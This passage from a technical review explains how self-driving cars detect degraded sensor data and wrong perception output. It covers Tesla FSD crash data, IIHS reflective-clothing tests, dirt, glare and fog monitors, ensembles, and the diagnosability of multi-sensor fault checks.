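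Complaints and recalls are likely to over-represent ghosts compared with missed objects. A driver alarmed by hard braking on an empty road may complain to the maker even if nothing hits the car. A missed object usually leaves no trace unless the car hits it or the driver has to swerve. Yet missed vehicles were the more dangerous error in the simulations by Nascimento and colleagues.

### What incident data leave out

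The FSD investigation began with crash reports, so it does not show how often the cameras were degraded without a crash. The nine crashes would not include drives where the monitor gave a timely warning in fog, or drives where it missed the degradation but the car did not crash, and there may have been thousands of either. NHTSA also selected these crashes because visibility was poor, so they cannot show whether FSD crashes more often in poor visibility than in clear weather.

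To calculate a crash rate, NHTSA would need to know how far cars had driven on FSD in conditions such as glare and fog. The agency has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, but those totals would combine miles driven in glare and fog with miles driven in clear weather.

The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. The nine crashes are therefore best read as a minimum, and the six further incidents may or may not be related.

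In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported on three more deadly crashes in which Tesla's systems were reportedly active. They noted that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn. A crash report that mentions FSD or Autopilot does not show that perception failed, because a driver may have overridden the system or another vehicle may have made the crash unavoidable.

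Statistics that favour the technology have similar weaknesses. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) cited a Reuters investigation which found that Tesla used weak and misleading analysis to claim that FSD is far safer than human driving. The letter is a critic's summary of Reuters's reporting, but the gaps it describes in federal data limit both sides of the argument. Crash counts, whether low or high, are hard to interpret without comparable mileage, roads and weather.

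Even a complete crash record may not identify the cause. Suppose a car hits a vehicle that it had been following into low sun. Several chains of events would lead to the same crash:

- The glare saturated the image, so the network had nothing to detect.
- The network found the vehicle but gave it a score below the threshold, and software discarded it.
- The network detected the vehicle in some frames, but the tracking software dropped it.
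- The object list was correct, and the planner made a bad decision.

To tell these possibilities apart, investigators need the camera images, the network's output and the planned path from the seconds before impact. Companies seldom publish such material, but NHTSA has asked Tesla for videos with and without annotations, and for reconstructions of the driver's display and the car's planned path.

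A crash that looks like a failure to detect an object can have another cause. In 2024, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled 672 vehicles after one hit a utility pole in Phoenix. According to Waymo's recall filing, the software had given the pole a low "damage score", an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do. Nothing in the filing suggested that glare, reflections or a blocked sensor played a part.

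### Reflective clothing on a test track

On a test track, researchers know what is in front of the car and can count every run, including those in which the car stops safely. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, tested pedestrian emergency braking this way in the 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester (*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, 2025).

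Each car drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult-sized dummy that crossed its path in the dark. The dummy wore black clothes, the same black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, a reflective jacket over black trousers, or white clothes. The strips were retroreflective and resembled those on road workers' clothes. Researchers ran the tests with no street lighting, with 10 lux on the crossing, or with the federally recommended 20 lux.

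The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the CX-5 in 88%. The Forester avoided it in every run but one, and in that run it slowed by more than 80%. The table shows how much the CR-V and CX-5 slowed on average with their low beams on.

| Car | Street lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
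| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

At 20 lux, the CX-5 slowed by 84% for a dummy in black clothes, but it didn't slow at all when researchers added reflective strips to those clothes. The car, speed and lighting were the same, so the strips almost certainly caused the difference. The same strips make a person much easier for a human driver to recognise, because they show the movement of the arms and legs.

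Other results are harder to interpret. The CR-V slowed more for white clothes at 10 lux than at 20, and the CX-5 slowed slightly less for them as the lighting improved. IIHS reported percentages but not the number of runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance. An average can also combine runs in which the car stopped with runs in which it barely braked.

IIHS does not know why two of the systems failed with the strips. The strips may have reflected enough light to saturate parts of the camera image, which would be a form of data corruption. Or the camera may have recorded them accurately, and the network may have had too few examples of such a pattern in its training data. IIHS reported how much the cars slowed but not whether they warned the driver, so the runs show failures to brake, but not whether each failure was silent.

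The CR-V failed even though IIHS had previously rated it "advanced", the second-highest rating, in its standard night-time test, where the dummies wore black shirts and blue trousers. The Forester had the highest rating, and IIHS had not rated the CX-5. The standard test could not reveal the weakness with reflective strips, and testing other clothes might reveal more weaknesses.

The collision rates depend on the mix of clothes and lighting that IIHS chose, so they do not apply to ordinary driving. Earlier IIHS research on real crashes found that pedestrian emergency braking reduces the rate of pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes almost no difference on dark roads.

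Newer cars appear to do better at night. *AAA*, an AASHTO Journal news item on track tests by the American motoring club AAA, reported that the systems avoided no night-time collisions in 2019 but 60% in 2025. The article concludes that the technology is significantly reducing night-time crashes, which track results alone cannot show. AAA also tested the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance workers wear. Depending on the system, it either helped the car avoid the pedestrian or caused the car to lose the pedestrian completely.

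## How can a vehicle tell that its sensor data are degraded?

A vehicle can run a monitor before or alongside the perception network to check the sensor data for dirt, glare, blur, fog or missing measurements. Tesla's degradation detection system is meant to do this. Such a monitor does not need the network's output, so it can raise an alarm even when the network has missed an object and given it no confidence score.

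*Fault Detection, Isolation, Identification and Recovery (FDIIR) Methods for Automotive Perception Sensors* (Goelles, Schlager and Muckenhuber, 2020) reviewed 95 publications on lidar faults. The most common detection method used only the sensor's own output. The second most common, with 12 publications, compared the lidar with a different type of sensor. A monitor that uses only one sensor's output can run inside that sensor and, unlike an electronic self-test of the chip or data link, can respond to dirt and weather. Bad weather and similar conditions appeared in 46 publications, but mechanical damage to the sensor cover appeared in only one.

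### Blur, contrast and a camera health score

A simple blur check compares each pixel with its neighbours. In a sharp image, a row of pixels across the edge of a dark car might have the values 20, 20, 200, 200. For the second pixel, the check adds the two neighbouring values and subtracts twice the pixel's own value, which gives 20 + 200 − 40 = 180. If blur changes the row to 20, 80, 140, 200, the result is 20 + 140 − 160 = 0. Software repeats this over the whole image, and blur is likely if nearly all the results are close to zero. Software can also check contrast by dividing the spread of the pixel values by their mean. Fog and veiling glare both lower this ratio.

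A blank wall also has few edges and little contrast, so neither measure alone can show that something is wrong with the image. One solution is to look for a sudden change. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes a monitor for surveillance cameras that looks only for a loss of texture when something covers the lens and for an abrupt change in brightness. In one test, it detected 92.5% of such events with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. On a public collection of recordings, it detected 67% of the events it was designed for and 1.6% of the others.

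The monitor raised no false alarms in about nine hours of normal video, but that is too short to rule out a true rate of one every three hours. The task would also be harder on a car than on a fixed surveillance camera, because a car's view changes all the time.

Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained a network to recognise 12 kinds of corruption in a single image, including fog, glare, blur and a covered lens. Aher altered KITTI street scenes by known amounts and combined the severities into a health score:

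H = (1 − s₁)^k₁ × (1 − s₂)^k₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^k₁₂

Each s is the severity of one corruption, from 0 to 1, and each k is a weight, from 0.76 for image compression to 1.84 for a covered lens. A score H of 0.9 or more counts as healthy, and a score below 0.6 counts as critical. If a covered lens has a severity of 0.5 and nothing else is wrong, H is 0.5^1.84, or 0.28, which is critical. The average of the 12 severities would be 0.04, which would make the camera look almost perfect.

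The network's estimates of H were off by 0.064 on average. Because Aher chose the formula's weights, this error measures only how well the network reproduces the formula, not how well the formula predicts danger. The error is also more than half the width of the healthy range, so the monitor would probably classify some clean images as degraded.

Aher also tested whether the alarm came before the YOLOv8 detector failed. With the alarm set at H = 0.8, it came an average of 0.47 earlier on the severity scale across seven kinds of corruption. This lead is measured in severity rather than time, and a splash of mud can raise the severity from one end of the scale to the other between two frames. For fog, H reaches 0.8 at a severity of about 0.16, so the alarm may also sound across a wide range of fog severities in which the detector still works.

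### Dirt on the lens

A car can clean a dirty lens, so it helps to know where the dirt is and how much it hides. *SoilingNet* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019) describes a dirt monitor developed at Valeo, a car-parts supplier. The researchers collected 76,448 images from four cameras around a car, and people outlined the dirty regions by hand. A region was "opaque" if nothing behind it was visible and "transparent" if it was blurred or distorted but the colours of the scene still showed through.

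The network divides each image into tiles and classifies the kinds of dirt in each one. It shares its early layers with the car's object detector, which saves computation. When it finds dirt, a cleaning system sprays the lens with warm water, and some systems then dry the lens with air. False alarms therefore waste water. If the dirt remains, software can lower the confidence of detections in the dirty area and keep using the rest of the image. This may not be enough, because a detection network combines information from across the image, so dirt in one place could affect its output elsewhere.

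Labelling each tile by its most common class can hide dirt. For example, a tile that is 47% clean, 35% opaque, 13% semi-transparent and 5% transparent would be labelled "clean", although dirt covers more than half of it. Das, Křížek and colleagues (2020), in *TiledSoilingNet*, therefore trained a network to estimate the share of each class. They also tested labelling by the most common class. The table includes that test, which counts any kind of dirt as dirt, even if the network chose the wrong kind.

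| Test | Dirty tiles or images detected | Clean ones wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues, tiles, all cameras | 99.2% | 9.0% |
| Uřičář and colleagues, images, trained and tested on front and rear cameras | 97.9% | 0.1% |
| Uřičář and colleagues, images, trained on front and rear, tested on all cameras | 95.8% | 29.9% |
| Uřičář and colleagues, images, trained and tested on all cameras | 99.9% | 0.1% |

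The third row shows how poorly a monitor can perform on images from a camera it was not trained on. The network raised almost no false alarms on the front and rear cameras, so it must have flagged about 60% of the clean images from the side cameras as degraded.

The last row probably overstates the network's performance, because the network had probably trained on most of the clean images. The row covers 29,354 of them, exactly the number in the training and test sets combined, but the test set had only 7,339. In another test by Uřičář and colleagues, which compared ways of training the network, it detected only 52% to 58% of cases, with false-alarm rates of 14% to 16%.

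Thin, transparent dirt was the hardest to classify. Das and colleagues found that their network correctly labelled 89% of opaque tiles but only 58% of transparent ones, and 24% of transparent tiles from the left camera. The network often mistook clouds and sun glare for opaque dirt. Motion blur at high speed can look like transparent dirt.

Valeo released 5,000 of its images as part of WoodScape, a public data set. The images come in runs of seven or eight consecutive frames. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) found that the official split puts frames from the same run into both the training and test sets, so a network can score well by recognising scenes from its training set. The paper also reports plainly wrong labels on 685 images, ambiguous labels on 519 and inconsistent labels on about 1,375.

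Beránek and colleagues kept each run together and trained networks to label every pixel. The best network labeled 94.0% of pixels correctly. They compare this with 87.4% for the earlier network from Das and colleagues, but note that the two results are not directly comparable. Das and colleagues measured the share of correct tiles, with only 16 tiles per image, on a much larger collection, while Beránek and colleagues used test labels that nobody had corrected.

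Movement in the image can also help a vehicle detect something on a camera lens. According to *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022), mud dries quickly and then stays in the same place in the image, while water and foam move. When the car is moving, a patch that stays still while everything around it changes is probably on the lens.

### Glare

Early glare detectors looked for saturated pixels, but a white van in the sun can saturate pixels too. A patent from the parts maker Continental Automotive, *Method and apparatus for glare detection*, uses the halo around the light instead. The software groups very bright pixels into areas. Around each area, it calculates how steeply brightness would fall if glare were the cause, compares this with the actual fall, and widens the glare region for as long as the two match. Brightness fades slowly around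 the sun, as it did in the halo that Alam and colleagues measured around a lamp, but it drops within a pixel or two at the edge of a white van, so the region stops growing there.

In *Let The Sunshine in*, Yahiaoui, Uřičář and colleagues (2020) detected sun glare by pairing classical image processing with a trained network that can take the whole image into account. Methods this different are less likely to make the same mistake. Either may fail with a new camera, because how glare looks depends on the camera's shutter speed and exposure (*Robust Glare Detection*, 2021). Reflective surfaces and lamps at night also cause glare, so a detector designed only for sun glare will miss some of it.

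### Lidar point counts and blocked windows

The simplest check on lidar data is to count the points in each scan. Dense smoke or a dirty cover weakens the laser light, so fewer echoes return. But the count also falls on an open road, where many beams go into the sky, and smoke can add false points close to the sensor. The count is therefore more useful when combined with other measurements.

Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, used 12 measurements to monitor the lidar on a ground robot in tunnels. For the first six, they divided the space around the robot into cubes with 3 m sides and recorded the number of points, the number of cubes containing points and four statistics on how densely the points filled those cubes. The other six were the strength of the echoes, the variation in that strength, the age of the latest scan, the movement of the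 average point position, the robot's rate of turn and the difference between lidar and radar estimates of the robot's position.

Mukherjee and colleagues trained a network on data from a run in clear air to compress and reconstruct sequences of these measurements. The reconstruction is close to the original when the lidar is healthy, but the error grows when smoke changes the measurements in a way the network has not seen. They set the alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of the errors in healthy data, so 1% of healthy sequences exceed it. At five scans a second, this would cause 180 false alarms an hour, so they averaged the error over the last 50 scans to suppress brief peaks. A separate timer raised an alarm if no new scan arrived for 1.5 seconds.

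The monitor responded in both smoke runs, one in which the lidar data gradually got worse and one in which they stopped. It raised no lasting alarm in the two clear runs, but one of these had supplied its training data, so only the other was an independent test of false alarms. Averaging over 50 scans can also delay an alarm, because those scans span ten seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 139 m.

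Two signs can reveal dirt on a lidar's window. The dirt reflects some of the laser light straight back, producing an unusually strong echo at almost zero distance. It also leaves a gap in the point cloud that stays in the same direction from the sensor as the car moves. Goelles and colleagues note that a layer of dirt, water, ice, salt or snow can cause missed objects, false detections or misclassification.

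Zhang and colleagues wrote in their 2021 survey of bad-weather sensing that it was still unclear whether lidars and cameras could detect their own contamination. They also described an industrial safety scanner that can detect nearby objects without false alarms even when sawdust sticks to its window, so a contaminated window does not always make a sensor's output wrong.

### Blocked radar and short visibility

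A radar often sits behind a bumper or badge, where wet snow or ice can weaken its signal without the driver noticing. While the car is moving, the radar normally receives echoes from the road, guard rails, signs and other vehicles. A blockage check raises an alarm if these echoes stay unusually weak or few. A long, empty road through flat country can have the same effect on the echoes, so the check has to wait before raising an alarm, which delays the warning of a real blockage.

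Possenti and colleagues describe a method for finding faults in cameras and lidars that uses radar as a reference and assumes the radar itself has no faults. That assumption is reasonable in fog, but not when wet snow covers the radar.

A vehicle can also estimate how far it can see. By day, fog multiplies the contrast between a dark object and the sky behind it by exp(−σd), where d is the distance to the object and σ measures the fog's density. Visibility is V = 3.912/σ. Suppose a camera measures a contrast of 0.04 when a road sign is 80 m away and 0.16 when it is 40 m away. The contrast rises fourfold over 40 m, so σ = ln 4 / 40 = 0.035 per metre and V is about 113 m.

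The distances must come from another source, such as a lidar or a map. Haze on the windscreen would not affect the estimate much if it weakened both contrasts by the same factor, so the method can help distinguish fog from dirty glass. The method does not work at night without a bright background.

Visibility can differ from the distance at which a network can detect an object. The formula assumes that an object remains visible until fog has reduced its contrast to 2% of the original. If a network needed a contrast of 0.10 to detect the sign in the example, it could not detect it beyond about 54 m.

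### Out-of-distribution detection

The checks above look for specific kinds of corruption, so they can miss kinds that nobody anticipated. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is more general because it measures how much an input differs from the training data, whatever the reason.

One common method measures distance in feature space. Before a network gives its answer, it turns the image into a list of numbers called features. Developers record the features of the training images, then calculate their average μ and a table Σ of how much they vary and how they vary together. The score for a new image with features x is its Mahalanobis distance from the average:

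D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

If the features vary independently, this means dividing each feature's difference from its average by its usual spread (its standard deviation), squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root.

Suppose a network has only two features, with averages of 10 and 4 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The table compares two new images.

| Image | Features | Ordinary distance from the average | Mahalanobis distance |
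|---|---|---|---|
| Clear street | 12 and 4.5 | 2.1 | √(1² + 1²) = 1.4 |
| Foggy street | 11 and 2 | 2.2 | √(0.5² + 4²) = 4.0 |

The ordinary distances are almost equal, but the foggy image's Mahalanobis distance is nearly three times the clear image's, because its second feature is four standard deviations from the average. If the features follow a normal distribution, 99% of images like the training data have a Mahalanobis distance below 3.0. An alarm set at 3.0 would flag the foggy image but not the clear one.

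Real networks have hundreds of features or more, and some versions of the method use a separate average for each class of object. The distance depends on which features the network has learned, so it stays small if a change in the image does not affect them.

### Degraded data and wrong output

The main objection to all these monitors is that they detect unusual or poor data, while the danger comes from wrong output. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about OOD detection. A network can be right about an image unlike its training data and wrong about an ordinary one, so the paper recommends judging monitors by how many of the network's mistakes they catch.

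One study simulated an ideal out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which rejects exactly the unfamiliar images, to rule out the weaknesses of particular detection methods. It tested the detector with two types of network on 27 combinations of ordinary and unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most tests. It missed more when the images had altered brightness, blur or coarser pixels, and it also rejected many correct answers.

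Their accuracy figures for one network show why. It classified 93.7% of a set of small photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell as the images became brighter. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of original and brightened images, and the monitor flags every brightened one.

| Brightness | Network's accuracy on brightened images | Share of all errors caught | Share of alarms where the network was wrong |
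|---|---|---|---|
| × 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 20% |
| × 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 45% |
| × 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 62% |

At double brightness, the monitor detects every altered image, but four out of five alarms reject a correct answer and about a quarter of the errors get through. The missed errors are on the original images, which have no alteration for the monitor to detect. These shares depend on the mix of images, and on a mostly clear drive, more of the errors would come from ordinary images.

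The experiments tested image classifiers on small photographs, not detectors on a car, but the same gap exists in driving. With dirt on the lens, Ceccarelli and Secci's detectors lost only about a point of accuracy on average, yet a good dirt monitor would raise an alarm on many of those images.

A mirror image of a car can be sharp and well lit, with no dirt or glare, so checks for blur, contrast and dirt would pass it. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector would pass it too, because the image's features resemble those of real cars in the training data. In lidar data, a reflection in a glass wall adds a few plausible points to an otherwise normal scan. If the network reports a car where there is only a reflection, the failure is silent even though every check has worked as designed.

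Aher accepts part of this objection, writing that image quality is not the same as reliable perception. A hazy image may still allow good detection, while a small patch of dirt over a pedestrian barely changes the image's overall statistics. Aher's monitor therefore also maps the unreliable parts of the image, and software can average the map inside each detected box. This makes the warning more relevant to the detected objects, but a pedestrian the network missed has no box and so gets no average. The overall health score is also independent of the detector by design, so it is the same in fog whether or not the detector copes well with fog.

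According to Guérin and colleagues, most out-of-distribution (OOD) methods can serve as error monitors without any change. One such method records the range of features found in the training images and raises an alarm when features fall outside that range. When the researchers left out the training images that the network itself had misclassified, the share of errors this method caught rose from 75% to 77%, while 68% of its alarms were still correct.

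Data monitors can also be useful without predicting each error. A dirt alarm can start the lens washer before the dirt hides anything, and the car can slow down when estimated visibility is low. Either response may prevent a failure, even if the object list was still correct when the response began.

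## How can a vehicle tell that its perception output is wrong?

A vehicle can check its object list against other networks, the detector's internal activations, earlier frames or another sensor. *Did You Miss the Sign?* (2019) describes an alarm for traffic signs that a detector misses. It divides methods of predicting failure into those that examine a vision system's output and those that examine its input with a separate system. Output checks can sometimes catch errors that input monitors miss, such as those caused by a sharp but mirrored image or a misaligned sensor. They work only if the second source of evidence does not share the detector's mistake.

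### Comparing several networks

A deep ensemble is a set of networks, often five, trained for the same task from different random starting values. The networks all fit the training images well, so their outputs usually match on similar images. Training doesn't make their outputs match on an image washed out by glare, so they often differ on such an image.

Suppose five networks score the same car, first in clear air and then against a low sun.

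| Image | Scores | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.92, 0.90, 0.94, 0.91, 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Low sun | 0.90, 0.20, 0.70, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

An ensemble can reveal a missed object if at least one of its networks detects it. With a score threshold of 0.5, for example, three networks detect the car in low sun and two miss it. A vehicle running only one of the two that miss it would list no objects on the road and would have no low score to warn it.

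Running five separately trained networks takes about five times the computing power of running one. Monte Carlo dropout is a less demanding approximation that needs only one trained network. During training, dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units for each image. Developers normally stop using it after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on and runs the network several times on each image, with different units off each time. A wide spread in the answers warns that the output may be wrong. Each run still takes time, and the runs are likely to share more mistakes than separately trained networks do because they all use the same learned weights.

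Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues included both methods in their 2019 study of classifiers on corrupted data, and ensembles held up best on most measures.

The benefit of using several networks depends on how often they fail together. If each of five networks independently missed a pedestrian 10% of the time, all five would miss the pedestrian once in 100,000 cases. If a fifth of each network's misses happened because glare erased the pedestrian from the image, all five would fail together in at least 2% of cases, or 2,000 times as often. Researchers have observed shared failures. Vassilev and colleagues' five detectors all missed the same stop sign, and flashing lights disturbed all four of Feldman and colleagues' detectors at once.

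### Predicting errors from internal activations

Introspection uses a second network, the monitor, to predict the detector's errors from its internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes in turning an image into boxes. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) first trained a detector on driving images and froze it. They then ran it on other labelled images and marked each one in which it missed at least one object. Finally, they trained the monitor to predict these marks from the activations at four depths in the detector. The monitor needs no labels while driving and runs in under a millisecond.

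Keser and Knoll tested two detectors on KITTI and on BDD100K, a larger and more varied collection of driving images. The table shows the AUROC, which here measures how well a monitor separates images with a missed object from the others. The last column shows how many images with missed objects the four-layer monitor failed to flag at its chosen alarm setting.

| Detector and images | Confidence scores only | Last layer only | Four layers | Error images not flagged |
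|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, KITTI | 85.4% | 89.1% | 91.2% | 21% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 73.5% | 79.3% | 84.2% | 20% |
| DETR, BDD100K | 79.8% | 77.4% | 80.5% | 13% |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 70.1% | 69.7% | 71.6% | 3% |

Adding the activations to the confidence scores clearly helped on KITTI, but it gained less than two points on the more varied images. A monitor can lower its miss rate by flagging more images, so the 3% miss rate in the last row is not enough to show that the monitor works well. With an AUROC of 71.6%, it can catch 97% of the bad images only if it also flags at least a quarter of the good ones.

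Some of the false alarms were not really false. In one, the detector had found distant vehicles that the human labellers had left out. However, the marks covered only missed objects, so the monitor never learned to predict when the detector would report objects that weren't there.

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether a monitor needs a network's activations on two driving networks. LaneSegNet draws a map of the lanes from seven camera images, and VAD plans the car's path. For LaneSegNet, they defined a failure as predicted lanes that were on average more than 0.5 m from the true ones. A monitor that used the activations had an AUROC of 78.0%, while one that used only features of the finished map, such as the lanes' length, curvature and confidence, had an AUROC of 82.5%. A monitor that used both had an AUROC of 81.1%.

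For VAD, a failure was an average error of more than 2 m in the planned path. A monitor using the activations scored 86.8%, while one using the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 92.4%. This comparison favours the second monitor, because its inputs include the planned path from which the error is calculated. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with other failures, such as coming too close to another road user or touching the edge of the road. Again, adding the activations brought no improvement that they could distinguish from chance.

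These results do not contradict Keser and Knoll's, because neither network detects objects in the usual sense. But of the monitors Keser and Knoll compared with their own, only one used the detector's output, and it used only the confidence scores. A monitor that also used the number, size and position of the boxes might have done as well as theirs.

The map test also provides little evidence about missed lanes, because Advani and colleagues averaged the error only over predicted lanes that matched a real one and left out images with no match.

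Neither study added corruption to the images. An introspection monitor is a trained network, and corruption may change the activations in ways not covered by its training data. Even a correct alarm applies to the whole image, so the vehicle can slow down, but the alarm does not show where an undetected pedestrian is.

### Objects that vanish or jump

*Failing to Learn* (2017), an early study of how a self-driving car could find its own detector's mistakes, points out that an ensemble of single-image detectors does not use earlier frames. A consistency check over time uses them to predict where each known object should be in the next frame, then compares the prediction with what the detector reports.

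Suppose a car is 40 m ahead and the gap is closing at 5 m/s. After 0.1 seconds, the distance should be 39.5 m. A report of 39.3 m is close enough. A report of 47 m would mean that the gap had grown by 7 m in 0.1 seconds, a rate of 252 km/h, so the new position or an earlier one must be wrong. If the detector reports no car, and nothing has passed in front of the car, the detector has probably lost it.

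In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) measured how much checks over time add to comparisons between sensors, using Baidu's open-source driving system, Apollo, in a simulator. For the best method, adding these checks raised the share of reported output faults that were real from about 90% to 97%. Its accuracy over all faults hardly changed, at 93.6% compared with 93.3%.

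Their checks compared only two consecutive readings. If a detector misses a car for two seconds, such a check flags an error only once, when the car disappears from the detector's output. After that, both readings show an empty road, so the check passes. The software has to keep a record of the car for longer, but not so long that the vehicle keeps braking for a car that has turned off the road.

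Tracking software can also hide repeated detector failures, because it is designed to fill short gaps in the detections and the object list may still look smooth. A monitor therefore needs the detections from before tracking.

Comparing detections across frames cannot reveal an object that the detector has never found, because there is no earlier position to compare. It also misses errors that persist. For example, a misaligned camera shifts every object by the same angle in every frame, and a pedestrian's reflection moves as smoothly as the pedestrian does.

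### Three sensors and one object

Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar all cover the road 40 m ahead, and each has its own detection software. A monitor compares their detections in pairs, and a comparison fails if one sensor detects an object there and the other does not.

| Camera | Lidar | Radar | Failed comparisons | Simplest explanation | Also possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Object | Object | None | There is an object | All three report the same ghost |
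| Nothing | Object | Object | Camera–lidar, camera–radar | The camera missed it | Lidar and radar report the same ghost |
| Object | Nothing | Nothing | Camera–lidar, camera–radar | The camera reports a ghost | Lidar and radar both missed it |
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | None | The road is clear | All three missed it |

In the second row, both failed comparisons involve the camera, while the lidar and radar agree. A fault in the camera would explain this, and so would matching faults in the lidar and radar. If each sensor is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, the camera fault is 99 times as likely as the matching faults. If one in ten of the lidar's errors has a cause that also makes the radar wrong in the same way, the camera fault is only about 10 times as likely.

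Without the radar, the monitor can only compare the camera with the lidar. If the lidar reports an object that the camera doesn't, either the camera has missed a real object or the lidar has reported a ghost. Each explanation requires exactly one fault, so the monitor can detect the error but can't tell which sensor is wrong. If the vehicle braked for anything that either sensor reported, it would brake for every ghost. If it required both sensors to agree, it would ignore any real object that either one missed.

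Fusing data from several sensors does not solve this problem. Possenti and colleagues note that fusion methods can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it.

In practice, comparisons also need some tolerance, because sensors measure at slightly different times and positions. Antonante and colleagues treated two positions as conflicting only if they were more than 2.5 m apart. A smaller tolerance would cause more false alarms, but a tolerance of 2.5 m can miss an error that places a pedestrian on the pavement when they are in the road.

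### How many faults can comparisons identify?

The table raises the general question of how many simultaneous faults a monitor can identify with certainty from a given set of comparisons. Computer scientists studied this in the 1960s for computers whose processors test each other. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) applied the idea to the modules of a perception system, and Antonante and colleagues later extended it to unreliable tests.

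A diagnostic graph represents each possible fault in the system as a point and links each test to the faults that could make it fail. The system is κ-diagnosable if the test results always identify exactly which faults are present when there are at most κ.

For tests that each compare two things, and that may pass when both are wrong in the same way, a graph with N possible faults is κ-diagnosable if it meets three conditions:

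- κ is at most (N − 1) / 2.
- Each possible fault takes part in at least κ tests.
- For every q from 0 to κ − 1, each group of N − 2κ + q possible faults shares tests with more than q faults outside the group.

With two sensors and one possible fault in each, N is 2, so κ, the number of faults that can be identified, is at most 0.5. Since κ must be a whole number, it is zero. This is why comparing the camera and lidar could reveal a conflict but not which of them was wrong. With three sensors, κ can be 1, and identifying two faults takes at least five sensors.

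The third condition concerns how the tests connect the sensors. Suppose a car has four sensors, and software compares the first with the second and the third with the fourth. The software cannot identify even one faulty sensor, because no test connects the two pairs, and each pair has the same problem as the two sensors above. Adding a comparison between the second and third sensors is enough to identify any single fault.

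The guarantee depends on how reliable the tests are. Antonante and colleagues built a graph for Apollo with 16 possible faults. Four were in its modules (the camera, lidar and radar detectors and the software that fuses their results). The other 12 were in the modules' outputs, each of which could have three kinds of fault: missed or ghost objects, wrong positions, and wrong classes. Eighteen tests compared the outputs in pairs.

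| How the tests behave | Faults that the monitor can always identify |
|---|---|
| A test fails whenever anything it covers is wrong | Up to 5 |
| A test may pass if everything it covers is wrong | Up to 3 |
| A test may pass whenever anything it covers is wrong | 0 |

The tests in the experiments most closely match the last row. The test for missed and ghost objects compares only the number of objects that two modules report. If the camera misses a pedestrian and reports a ghost elsewhere, the counts match and the test passes. Antonante and colleagues themselves assumed the behaviour in the last row when they ran a method based on fixed logic. The graph shows where a system needs more comparisons, but it provides no guarantee for this system.

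### The Apollo experiments

A monitor without a guarantee can still be right most of the time. Antonante and colleagues tested Apollo in ten simulated scenarios, at different times of day and in different weather. The scenarios included an overturned lorry, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and two turkeys in the road. Every 0.3 seconds, the monitor ran its 18 tests and tried to identify any faults. The simulator supplied the correct answers for comparison.

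The table compares four methods on two tasks: identifying which faults are present and detecting whether there is any fault. It uses the results obtained without checks over time.

| Method | Accuracy on which faults | Accuracy on any fault |
|---|---|---|
| Find the most probable combination of faults | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Find the fewest faults that explain the failed tests | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Treat the less reliable module as wrong | 92.4% | 89.1% |
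| Treat both modules as wrong | 84.9% | 89.1% |

The first method learns from training data how often each test is wrong. It was the most accurate at identifying faults, though the paper's text overstates this result by reporting 96.7% as the overall figure when it applies only to outputs. It was the least accurate of the four at detecting that anything was wrong, because it sometimes dismisses a failed test as a false alarm. Raising an alarm at any failed test worked better for detection, which is enough if the vehicle only has to decide whether to slow down.

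The third method identified faults nearly as well, although it uses only a fixed ranking of reliability. Antonante and colleagues ranked the radar as most reliable, followed by the fusion software, the lidar and the camera. This ranking worked in these scenarios, but it would identify the wrong sensor as faulty when wet snow covers the radar.

Accuracy also hides many missed faults, because it counts every fault that the method correctly marks as absent. The first method was right 85% of the time when it reported a fault, but it found only 67% of the faults present. The test set had only 165 samples. If samples from the same drive were in both the training and test sets, the results would favour the methods that learn from data.

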